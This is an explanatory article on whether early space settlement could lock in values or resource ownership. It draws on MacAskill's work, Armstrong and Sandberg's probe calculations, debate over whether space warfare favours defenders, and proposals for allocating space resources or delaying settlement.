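# Space settlement as a route to the long-term lock-in of values

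## The claim in What We Owe the Future and how MacAskill developed it

Space settlement means building lasting outposts beyond Earth, inhabited by people or run by machines. Most discussion of it concerns engineering, cost and law. A small literature in philosophy also raises the worry that the values and institutions of whoever settles first could become fixed over a large part of the reachable universe for millions of years or longer. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can, raised this possibility in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and proposed a mechanism for it three years later.

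The book argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". That wording comes from *What We Owe The Future*, an introduction to the book by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Space matters to longtermists because most of the future could happen there. In the book's *End Notes*, MacAskill writes that Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps five hundred million more years, while some stars will shine for trillions. He says the Milky Way has one hundred to four hundred billion stars and cites two estimates of how many galaxies people could ever reach or affect, 4.3 billion and about 20 billion.

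MacAskill thinks that much of this future is still undecided and that a single event could settle it. He calls such an event value lock-in, after which one value system, or a narrow set of them, persists for an extremely long time. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, gives two examples from the book: the founding of a world government and the rise of a dominant artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out a fixed set of rules. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do.

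Near-term space settlement is another possible point of lock-in. As Reason's reviewer summarizes the argument, the first settlers would establish norms, laws and a distribution of power, and these could determine who may reach and use other celestial bodies. Present inequalities could then continue far into the future. The reviewer presents this as a worry about what could happen and gives no probability. This account also doesn't explain why later generations in space could not rewrite their founders' laws, as former colonies on Earth have done many times.

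MacAskill gives far more attention to AGI than to space settlement. Of the 132 end notes to the chapter on value lock-in, about forty concern AI and three touch on space. One of the three describes "The Last Judgment", a 1927 essay in which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined humanity settling Venus and then the Milky Way. Haldane's settlers look back on individual liberty, happiness, art and music as "aberrations" that nearly caused human extinction. A eugenics programme produces the people who escape to Venus, where society controls the evolution of every individual. In the note, MacAskill calls this vision disturbing and "arguably an example of flawed value lock-in".

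Another of the three notes is about energy. The sunlight that hits Earth carries about 1.3 × 10^17 watts. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star, could capture about 4 × 10^26 watts from the sun, three billion times as much. The note's place in the sequence suggests that it belongs to a passage on competition between cultures, where MacAskill writes that a trait can spread by giving a group "greater ability to survive or thrive in a novel environment". If so, the book connects space to values in a second way. A culture unusually keen to settle space might come to outweigh the others through resources alone, whatever rules the first settlers wrote.

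The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes that line in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complained that MacAskill had mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, decentralised competition in a stable universe selects the fittest values. Space settlement fits neither description very well, because the first settlers could write the rules without ruling Earth or having especially fit values, as long as they arrived early and stayed.

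MacAskill's remedy in the book is a "long reflection", a stable period in which people debate what a good society would be. According to passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking "irreversible actions like locking in values or spreading across the stars". So MacAskill already considered interstellar expansion irreversible, like lock-in.

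Fin Moorhouse discusses similar ideas in *Space governance*, an 80,000 Hours profile first published a few months before the book and updated since. He describes two scenarios. In the slow one, settlement takes a century or more, and a founding document shapes it much as the United States Constitution shaped a country whose population grew more than a hundredfold. In the fast one, people quickly launch small self-replicating probes, which settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. The values and forms of government sent out with the probes might then last for an extraordinarily long time. Moorhouse quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who thinks whoever runs the expansion might be able to choose the settlements' rulers and values "in a way that is stable for many billions of years".

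### Why "lock-in" is an awkward term

MacAskill returned to the subject in August 2025 with *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay keeps the term "lock-in" but gives it a smaller role, since the term suggests a state that society cannot leave, perhaps because nobody has a good way out. In one of the essay's central cases, a group of powerful people shape society in a certain way and go on doing so forever, even though they could change their minds.

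Defining lock-in as any state that very probably persists is a problem because it requires deciding what counts as the same state. A loose standard includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society confined to a narrow range of changing paths, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. Some events also shape much of the future without locking in a particular state. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. A hegemon is a single state, company, coalition or world government with more power than all its rivals combined. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following ages, but which country won could still matter enormously.

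The best definition MacAskill knows of comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if two things hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability.

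In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of "global value lock-in", powerful actors might at first end up adopting many different values. After lock-in, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition judges what might happen, and what is unlikely, from the viewpoint of a hugely informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random.

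*AGI and Lock-in* gives an example in which many independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible. This is a lock-in event because it settles the previously open question of whether humanity will ever act as one. The event meets the 2023 definition of lock-in, but it could easily fail the book's definition of value lock-in because no single value system has won.

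On the 2023 definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, because nothing marks the exact point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction "significant". MacAskill therefore prefers a broader term, persistent path-dependence. An effect has to meet three conditions to qualify, as the Forethought essay sets them out:

- It could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, assuming that life is long.
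- It should change, in expectation, what we think about the value of future civilisation, even in the very distant future.

MacAskill also estimates how much this century might settle. The expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third, and most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Write V for the value of the long-run future and C for everything that happens this century. Then the total variance splits into two parts:

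Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first part is the average spread that would remain for someone who knew how the century had gone. The second is the spread that this knowledge would remove, which MacAskill's estimate implies is about a third of the total. The essay gives no separate figure for space settlement.

### What the essay adds to the book

MacAskill wrote the Forethought essay to answer sceptics who say that the effects of nearly everything people do, except preventing extinction, will "wash out" over long enough periods. He replies that extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no intelligent life re-evolved on Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing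 human extinction would then mainly change who occupies the region, and anyone who cares about that has already accepted that one civilisation's future can be predictably better than another's.

The essay then lists two groups of mechanisms that could make effects last. Some technologies would give people more control over the future: institutions run by AGI, immortality, the design of new beings, and the power to rewrite one's own beliefs and preferences. Other developments would remove sources of disruption. One is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented nearly every useful technology, so that no new invention can upset the existing order. Another is a global concentration of power. The last is defence-dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them by force.

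MacAskill brings space settlement into his discussion of defence-dominance, which fills a gap in the book's claim. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, whoever holds them at the start could "in principle" hold them indefinitely. Later generations elsewhere might dislike the original division, but they could not overturn it by conquest. Owners might trade some systems or give them away, but MacAskill argues that the final allocation would still depend heavily on the starting one.

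Since 2022, the emphasis has moved from rules to possession. Reason's reviewer described rules that decide who gets access to space, which someone has to keep enforcing. MacAskill's Forethought essay is about who possesses the resources there, and lock-in through possession requires less deliberate planning. A ruler who wants an AGI to enforce a constitution forever must draft the constitution, build the AGI and give it power. But if space is defence-dominant, path-dependence "occurs by default", as MacAskill puts it, because a group that has the resources keeps them unless it chooses to give them up. The people who choose the allocation procedure may therefore determine the distant balance of power without considering it. The mechanism also doesn't require a hegemon, since a stable balance among several powers would be enough.

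The timetable has changed too. In the book, the long reflection was to take many centuries. In the essay, MacAskill assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it will speed up technological development so much that civilisation goes through the relevant technologies in years or decades. In a short summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI progress that feeds on itself) starts within ten years at more than one in three. He adds that he is "not very confident" that the events he lists will happen, but thinks them likely enough to be worth trying to steer.

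### The argument in five steps

MacAskill does not number the steps of the space argument. Put together from the book and the Forethought essay, they run as follows.

1. **A few actors can reach vast resources early.** Sending small spacecraft to other stars at close to the speed of light would take only a tiny share of the sun's energy, and machines on board could build an industrial base on arrival.
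2. **Some rule or race allocates those resources.** It might be first come, first served, an auction, or a procedure that someone designed on principle. MacAskill has also suggested, in *How to make the future better*, that delaying settlement might keep options open.
3. **The holders can keep what they have.** This is the step that depends on defence-dominance.
4. **The holders' values persist.** The owners might live indefinitely, design successors who share their outlook, or hand enforcement to AGI-run institutions.
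5. **This could begin within decades.** The technology for widespread settlement might follow soon after an intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 to 3 would determine only who owns what. Step 4 extends the argument to values, which MacAskill mostly cares about. The essay counts among them values that include a method for their own revision, and treats their survival as much more important than the survival of any person or regime. Step 5 is separate from the other four, which could all be true of a settlement ten thousand years from now. People today would then have much less reason to think about it.

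The five steps only partly match the three conditions for persistent path-dependence. History could go either way at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 make the result last. None of the steps shows that the outcome is predictably better or worse. That requires a further judgement that some holders, or some ways of choosing them, would lead to better futures than others.

The conclusion can also be read in two ways. On the strong reading, a single state, company or AI system controls the expansion, and its values spread to every settlement. Karnofsky's remark about whoever runs the process suggests this reading, as does Haldane's story. It requires step 1 to produce one winner, or one authority over all the launches. Since no outside rival would remain, step 3 would then depend on whether distant settlements stay loyal to their founder.

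On the weaker reading, there can be several settlers, and the starting distribution among them persists. Suppose that three powers begin with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the reachable star systems. A billion years later, after much trade, the shares might be 45, 33 and 22. A power that began with no star systems would still have none, and the values it would have brought would have no territory of their own. MacAskill's wording about star systems in the Forethought essay supports this reading. Step 1 can then be weaker, but step 3 must be stronger, because every holder has to be safe from all the others. The conclusion also changes, since settlers with very different values could produce persistent path-dependence without value lock-in in the book's sense.

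## How the first settlers could take most of the resources, and proposals to prevent it

Whether expansion into space produces one winner or several depends partly on how many resources it requires. If launching probes to other galaxies took a civilisation's whole output for centuries, few could attempt it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that launching them would take far less. Each probe carries a self-copying machine, or replicator, which they assume weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak tree. A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun powered by a Dyson swarm, accelerates the probes, so they need no fuel to get up to speed.

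The simplest case is a 1 kg probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At this speed γ is about 7.09, which gives roughly 5.5 × 10^17 joules. A hundred billion such probes would carry 5.5 × 10^28 joules. The sun's full output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, would supply that in about 140 seconds if none were wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg do allow for waste. They assume that collectors convert a third of the sunlight and launchers use half of what they receive, and they send 40 probes to each of 4.1 billion galaxies. Their total comes to about 24 minutes of sunlight. (Their table prints a figure ten times too high for the energy of a single probe, but the total is right.)

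The 140-second figure leaves out braking. A probe without a rocket could stop only at very distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would have removed most of its speed. Any other probe has to carry its braking fuel all the way, and the fuel needed grows exponentially with speed. With a fusion rocket, a 30-gram replicator travelling at 80% of light speed needs a probe of about 15 tonnes. At 99%, it needs more than a billion tonnes. The "six hours" in the title is based on the 15-tonne probes. The replicator's weight matters just as much. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, the six hours become 11,400 years.

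Dust is another problem. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 probes to each galaxy. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, and they concede that probes may have to launch from staging points outside the Milky Way rather than directly from the sun. The energy figures also exclude building the swarm and the launchers. Even so, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Beren, 2026) still starts from the result that probes need little energy, and asks what they would do on arrival.

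If launching probes takes few resources, latecomers benefit too. A rival with a thousandth of the same swarm could launch in about eight months the fleet that the full swarm could launch in six hours, and both fleets would then travel for millions or billions of years. Speed could easily matter more than the starting date. Over a billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion, probes at 99% of light speed arrive about 240 million years before probes at 80%. So being able to launch probes easily isn't enough to secure most of the universe for whoever launches first. The first mover would also have to stop others from launching, or win or deter any fight between star systems.

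### The Dyson swarm and the value of a head start

The argument that one early settler could take most of the resources looks stronger inside the solar system. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that a country or company could seize unowned resources there and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. It might outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone.

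A Dyson swarm could work this way because its collectors can power the production of more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels run machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into space, where factories take five years to turn half of it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

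Suppose two rivals make the same initial investment K, the second starts t years after the first, and both grow at a constant rate g. After T years the first has Ke^(gT) and the second has Ke^(g(T−t)). The first has e^(gt) times as much as the second for as long as both keep growing at this rate.

In one scenario that longtermists have discussed, a rival who starts four years late must invest about 80 times as much as the first mover did to catch up. This implies that the growth rate g is about 1.1 per year, so holdings double every seven or eight months. At that rate, a rival who started one year late would have to invest three times as much as the first mover. If holdings doubled only every five years, a rival who started four years late would have to invest 1.7 times as much. The size of the first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from starting before one's rivals, therefore depends on a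 growth rate that nobody has been able to measure.

Even a small part of the swarm would supply an enormous amount of energy. Collectors that caught a thousandth of the sun's light and converted a third of it would supply about 1.3 × 10^23 watts, which is about a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and roughly six billion times the power that humanity uses today.

One objection to this argument is that the four-year gap might never arise. Anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth as well, and every power with the technology would have a strong reason to start growing at once, because waiting a year would be disastrous. The best reply is that much less energy is available on Earth, so a country that put its early investment into space could eventually overtake a richer one that kept building at home. But this would require the richer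 country to misjudge the race for years.

Another objection is that none of the industry exists, since nobody has built a factory that copies itself, let alone one that works in deep space without repair crews. Armstrong and Sandberg treat artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia". Their 31-year estimate starts only once the machines are ready, so it gives little support to the claim that settlement could begin within decades, which depends on AGI speeding up the research.

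A secret head start is also implausible, because the programme would probably have to be larger than Apollo, with many launches and suppliers. Parts of it could be hidden, since thin collectors turned edge-on would be hard to see from Earth and a company could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining. But MacAskill himself expects rapid industrial growth to be generally visible, which is one reason he thinks governments could regulate it.

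A rival that falls far behind might still have enough energy to settle other galaxies. If the first mover holds 80 times as much as its rival when the swarm is complete, the rival has about 1.2% of the sun's output. With that, it could launch Armstrong and Sandberg's fleet, which would take six hours of the sun's full output, in about three weeks. To keep the rival out of other galaxies, the leader would have to take hostile action, such as shading the rival's collectors or shooting down its probes.

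### Could the first mover block everyone else?

One hostile plan is to leave Earth first and then fill its orbit with debris, so that nobody can follow. Fin Moorhouse examined this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). He models the expected number of fatal collisions during a launch as

E[C] = nσvT

where n is the density of dangerous debris, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the relative speed and T the time spent in the crowded zone. The chance of getting through is e^(−E[C]). A rocket crosses low orbit in about eight minutes, and at present Moorhouse expects one fatal collision in two million launches.

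Accidental collisions alone would probably not trap anyone on Earth. The usual worry is Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each collision cause further collisions. On pessimistic assumptions, Moorhouse estimates that each rocket launched afterwards would have an expected 0.25 fatal collisions, so about 78% would still get through. Satellites would be at much greater risk because they stay in the crowded zone for years.

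Deliberately released debris could be far worse. If each launch faced an average of 100 fatal collisions, sending more rockets would be hopeless. By Moorhouse's formula, creating that much danger would take about 590,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized pellets. (The note gives 58,000 tons, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms.) Launching them would take nearly 4,000 flights of a rocket that carries 150 tonnes, and it would be hard to hide the flights or protect the launch sites. Launching the debris from the Moon wouldn't help much, since anything thrown towards Earth has to brake before it settles into low orbit.

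Shielding also helps those trying to leave. A thin outer sheet can shatter a small, very fast fragment, and the wall behind it then absorbs the spray. If this made 99 in 100 hits harmless, the expected number of fatal hits per launch would fall from 100 to one, and more than a third of launches would succeed. Moorhouse thinks this much protection is feasible, though he is unsure whether it would hold against debris designed to defeat it.

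He came to think that deliberate debris matters much less for the long-term future than he had expected. But Forethought's note doesn't cover sabotage of launch sites or weapons that hit rockets on the way up, which he says could be far more effective. He also points out that a first mover who grows faster than everyone else doesn't need to block them.

### Finders-keepers, auctions and shares

If several parties can reach space, MacAskill thinks resources are reasonably likely to be divided in practice by "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to take them holds them indefinitely. He considers this very unlikely to be the best rule and fears it could waste almost all of the future's potential value.

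Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are much less worried about first settlers taking most of the resources. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them, regardless of who owned them first. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Hoarding a resource also encourages others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib prefer clearly defined, medium-sized parcels of private property, even if people acquire them by seizure. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to develop anything, while dividing space into tiny equal shares would force every developer to bargain with many owners.

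This is a good argument about efficiency, but it does less to show that first claims won't matter. One of the theorems that Goldstein and Salib rely on holds that markets can reach any efficient allocation "given a suitable initial distribution", which fits MacAskill's point that the final allocation depends on the starting one. Seizure also doesn't keep the parcels medium-sized. And a government could break up Standard Oil, but might not be able to break up a company with most of the solar system's energy.

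Another problem with finders-keepers is that claimants have an incentive to spend resources competing for unclaimed property, as Friedman notes in *Property Rights in Space*. Some have argued that homesteading in the United States wasted much of the land's value in this way, because people settled it too early. In space, finders-keepers would reward people for launching before they had thought about what to launch.

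An auction would remove the reason to rush, since resources would go to the highest bidder rather than the first to arrive. It would also favour whoever was richest at the time of the sale, and it needs a seller whose right to sell everyone accepts. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe has proposed a variant, which Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes. People would hold plots for a limited time and pay a rent that rose and fell with demand, with partial rebates for certain uses, such as those that helped to reduce poverty. Of these schemes, Lowe's would do most to weaken path-dependence, because plots would keep returning to the market. It assumes that somebody can evict a tenant, which seems more plausible on the Moon than in another star system.

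Space resources could be allocated according to what people are owed, for example in equal shares. MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should receive shares, and what to do about people who don't want to own a distant star. Equal shares per country would also produce very different owners than equal shares per person. According to Foresight Institute's *space development property rights legal considerations*, when radio frequencies were divided among countries, giving each country one slot left small nations with large amounts of bandwidth to sell.

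### What the law allows, and who can reach orbit

Existing law settles very little of this. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty declares space open to all and bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) points out that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism and provides no jurisdiction over commercial disputes. The United States' 2015 Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act gives its citizens the right to sell resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, which 67 countries had signed by mid-2026, affirm that extraction is not "national appropriation" under the treaty and let operators set up safety zones around their sites.

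On this reading, an American company may mine an asteroid and sell the metal, but it may not make the United States sovereign over the asteroid. Neither the treaty's ban nor the American law clearly covers a company that uses up the whole asteroid. The rules are even less clear for sunlight, because a collector orbiting the sun needs no claim to any celestial body. The Accords don't bind China or Russia, which have their own framework for a lunar base. The 1979 Moon Agreement set stricter rules on resources, but 80,000 Hours notes that the biggest space powers didn't join it.

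Access to orbit has become highly concentrated. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. Reusable rockets made its Starlink satellites affordable, and launching those satellites provided enough business to cover the cost of the rockets. In 2025, 72% of SpaceX's launches carried its own satellites. The American government depends on the company and, because of its rivalry with China, has a reason not to restrain it. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts in 2025, its chief executive threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

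Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, which European states chartered to trade overseas and which came to govern territory. Reform tended to come only after a crisis, and the British government didn't take over the British company's Indian territories until 1858. The comparison gives more reason to worry about dependence than about permanent ownership. SpaceX controls much of the access to space but almost none of the resources there, and its rise from under 10% of the launch market shows how quickly market share can shift.

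Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that if data centres move into orbit in the 2030s, power over AI will shift from the many places that now host them to a few launch sites and the federal agencies that license spaceflight. The move would also give companies a commercial reason to build large solar-powered industry in space long before anyone tried to settle it.

### Proposals for delay

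Some longtermists would rather postpone dividing up space than choose a rule now. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources. The loss from waiting looks small. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

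MacAskill offers several narrower versions in *How to make the future better*. Restrictions could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, except for verified scientific missions. He thinks such a requirement might meet little resistance today, because the relevant governments and companies consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely within the next few decades. By the time they change their minds, it may be only a few years away.

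80,000 Hours suggests that uncrewed missions should be able to receive and act on later instructions from Earth. A settlement could then change course if the world agreed that it should. This would make an early launch less final, provided that the machines kept following these instructions.

80,000 Hours warns that seriously delaying space settlement can require an infeasible amount of multilateral cooperation, since companies want the profits and governments fear that an adversary will dominate space. Rapid growth makes cooperation harder, because if a one-year lead triples a country's holdings, each country has a very strong incentive to break the ban a year early. A ban would therefore be more useful, but harder to keep, the faster space industry could grow. MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful, because most leaders would dislike explosive growth that threatened their own position, and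 because countries that can watch one another build can respond to cheating by breaking the ban themselves.

A ban that did work could create a different danger, because whoever enforced it would need the power to inspect and overrule every government and company, and might not give that power up. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar trade-off, in which a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future permanently 5% worse. On those numbers, the world is better off taking the risk. An authority that kept humanity on Earth indefinitely could do much more damage than a 5% loss. 80,000 Hours adds a milder worry that rules written now may be worse than the ones people would write later.

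To deal with this, MacAskill proposes expiry clauses, under which major new laws and institutions would lapse unless people actively renewed them. They might lapse after perhaps 20 years, or after a set amount of computation in case AI speeds up the pace of change. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

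Intelsat's members had a shared network to run when they renegotiated their interim terms, but countries under a temporary launch ban would have a strong reason to spend it building rockets for the race that could begin when it expired. An expiry clause would therefore work best if countries used that time to agree on how to divide the resources beyond Earth.

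## Whether settlers could hold star systems against rivals

A rule for dividing up space has lasting effects only if the owners can keep what they receive. MacAskill's argument that the starting distribution of star systems could last indefinitely depends on star systems being strongly defence-dominant, meaning much easier to defend than to conquer. He acknowledges in the Forethought essay that past periods of defence-dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches protected people until attackers found a way past them. For space to be different, defenders would have to keep their advantage until technological maturity, when no new weapons are left to invent, and still have it then.

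Holding territory indefinitely is also much harder than surviving one war. Suppose a settlement has a constant 1% chance of falling in every million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per million years. Rivals would therefore have to see so little chance of success that they almost never attacked, since winning most wars would not be enough to keep the risk that low.

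### A war between two galaxies

Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) makes the most detailed case that defenders would have the advantage. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy has a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. The two sides are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender.

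Lasers are the attacker's most frightening weapon because they give no warning: the first light to arrive is the attack itself. In Millidge's example, Dyson swarms across a galaxy together deliver 10^35 watts to one spot. Blowing Earth apart takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, so the beam would need

2.2 × 10^32 J ÷ 10^35 W ≈ 0.002 seconds

(Millidge gives ten microseconds, and Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis in a 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours, gives "a few". Both figures are a few hundred times too short or more.)

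The beam is hard to aim because the attacker sees the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat with a small engine could be almost anywhere by then. In Millidge's scenario, the defenders therefore extract hydrogen from their stars and live in billions of habitats that burn it as fuel and keep changing course at random. Scattering makes them safer, but they collect energy less efficiently and take longer to communicate with each other.

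An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the lasers would have to be much larger than Millidge assumes. A beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. Millidge mentions widths of thousands of kilometres. With a wavelength of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius would need an array about 100 million kilometres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the sun. (The critique gives a width at least a thousand times greater still, which the same formula doesn't support.) A Dyson swarm could be that wide, but its parts would have to work together as one instrument. This correction makes attack harder, and the critique accepts that defence probably wins at this scale.

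Attackers could also throw solid objects at close to the speed of light. These projectiles can steer, so they can follow a moving habitat, but light from the launch gets there before them. At 90% of light speed, a defender who saw the launch would have

d/v − d/c = 2,500,000/0.9 − 2,500,000 ≈ 278,000 years

of warning. A stealthy launch would shorten this, though Wiblin says that spotting a projectile already inside the galaxy could still leave decades or centuries. The defender doesn't have to destroy it, because a small sideways push sends it harmlessly into empty space.

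Another dispute is over how small a push defenders would need to deflect a projectile. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* estimates that moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course would take about 10^20 joules, less than a millionth of the energy needed to launch it at 90% of light speed. Time is a bigger problem than energy. The estimate allows the defender about 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cross the last light-hour. But someone at the target would see it enter that light-hour only about 400 seconds before impact, because it follows so closely behind its own light. Defenders would need outposts much farther out, with their own lasers or a way to fire before the target saw anything. Millidge assumes defenders have a sensor network reaching far beyond the galaxy, which a young settlement would lack.

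An attacker who wants to take territory rather than destroy it has to send ships that can stop. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, a 1,000-tonne warship that had to brake from 80% of light speed would weigh 500 million tonnes at launch. Braking also points the exhaust at the enemy. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), expects the burn to last thousands of years and to be obvious to any reasonable civilisation. Magnetic sails would save the fuel but would also give off radiation as they slowed the ship. On arrival, the invaders would face an enemy with factories close by, while their own supplies would be millions of years away.

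An attacker from another galaxy would have a better chance with small self-replicating probes than by firing from a distance. A few probes that slipped through could hide, multiply and build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where aiming data would be thousands of years old instead of millions. Millidge expects a serious attacker to try this after a long bombardment. In his scenario, defenders have to monitor every substantial use of matter and energy in their galaxy to prevent it.

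On this analysis, conquest is possible in principle but would use more resources than it gained. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by converting its own galaxy than by attacking another. Wiblin infers from this that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it", and that a settlement phase of a few million years will largely decide who owns what for the rest of time. MacAskill reaches the same conclusion about star systems.

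### From galaxies to star systems

The change of unit makes a large difference. Millidge himself thinks that offence and defence are much more finely balanced between neighbouring stars, where he gives the defender only a small advantage. The same formulas show why:

| | Stars 10 light years apart | Galaxies 2.5 million light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Age of aiming data when a laser hits | 20 years | 5 million years |
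| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 13 months | 278,000 years |
| Laser width for a spot 300 km in radius | about 400 km | about 100 million km |
| How far a target strays after changing speed by 1 metre per second | 630,000 km | 160 billion km |

Suppose a laser can strike a thousand spots a second, which is within the range Millidge considers. If we ignore gravity, it would need about 75 minutes to cover everywhere the straying target might be at a distance of ten light years. Between galaxies, the same search would take about nine million years. Defenders near the attacker could still dodge, but they would need to change velocity by more. A change of 100 metres per second would stretch the 75 minutes to about 17 months. Solar collectors are less agile than habitats, and they may be most of what a young settlement has to defend.

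In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, who co-authored the probe calculations, also says the answer depends on distance. He considers war in Earth orbit very dangerous, because everything is close together and moving fast. He thinks spreading out makes people safer until better engines make other star systems easy to reach. Within a settled galaxy, he thinks it's unclear who would have the advantage. He expects peace at the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions apart until even light can't pass between them.

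A settlement's age matters as well as its distance from rivals. In the debate among longtermists, one participant's personal estimate is that attackers have a strong advantage for the first twenty years or so after settlers arrive, because the settlers have spacecraft but no serious defences. Once both sides have Dyson swarms, the defender's estimated advantage is about 5 to 1, and perhaps as much as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender with a swarm equal to the attacker's would need only a fifth of it to hold out against the attacker's whole swarm.

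Settlers might be able to hold star systems against rivals, though this is a guess. A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and reveal the rest. Repairing damage might take fewer resources than sending weapons between stars. An attacker a hundred light years away would have to wait a century after each strike to see whether it had worked, and the defenders could rebuild in the meantime. They might also keep ships outside the system, ready to return after the bombardment. The main counterargument is that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge attacks, in which case settlers would have to build less efficient ones to defend themselves.

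If new settlements are vulnerable for twenty years, the first settlers need to arrive at least twenty years before their rivals. Faster probes can provide that lead, but only over long distances. A fleet at 99% of light speed would beat one at 80% by only 2.4 years to a star ten light years away, but by about 600,000 years to Andromeda. A ten-year head start at the same speed stays ten years at any distance, so a latecomer whose probes were just 0.1% faster could easily overcome it on the way to Andromeda, where it would gain 2,500 years.

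MacAskill's conclusion therefore still partly holds. Almost all the reachable stars are in other galaxies, where settlers with a small advantage in speed could arrive early enough to prepare for rivals. Fighting over the nearest few thousand star systems might not much change how the universe is divided overall, unless the winner could also stop the losers from launching probes. But several fleets might reach the same galaxy within a few years of one another, and Millidge expects short wars in such cases. MacAskill's "starting distribution" would then have to mean the distribution after those wars.

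A 5 to 1 defensive advantage would also protect some owners better than others. If three powers held 50, 30 and 20 percent of the star systems, the two larger ones together would outnumber the smallest by 4 to 1. The smallest could hold out, but it would have to use 80% of its energy. A power with 1% could not hold out against all the others combined. These calculations assume that each power can use all its resources wherever the fighting is. An attacker could concentrate a hundred systems' lasers on one isolated system, and news of the attack might take centuries to reach the victim's allies. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* makes a related criticism of Millidge, calling his reasoning circular because he assumes two equal sides when sides are normally unequal.

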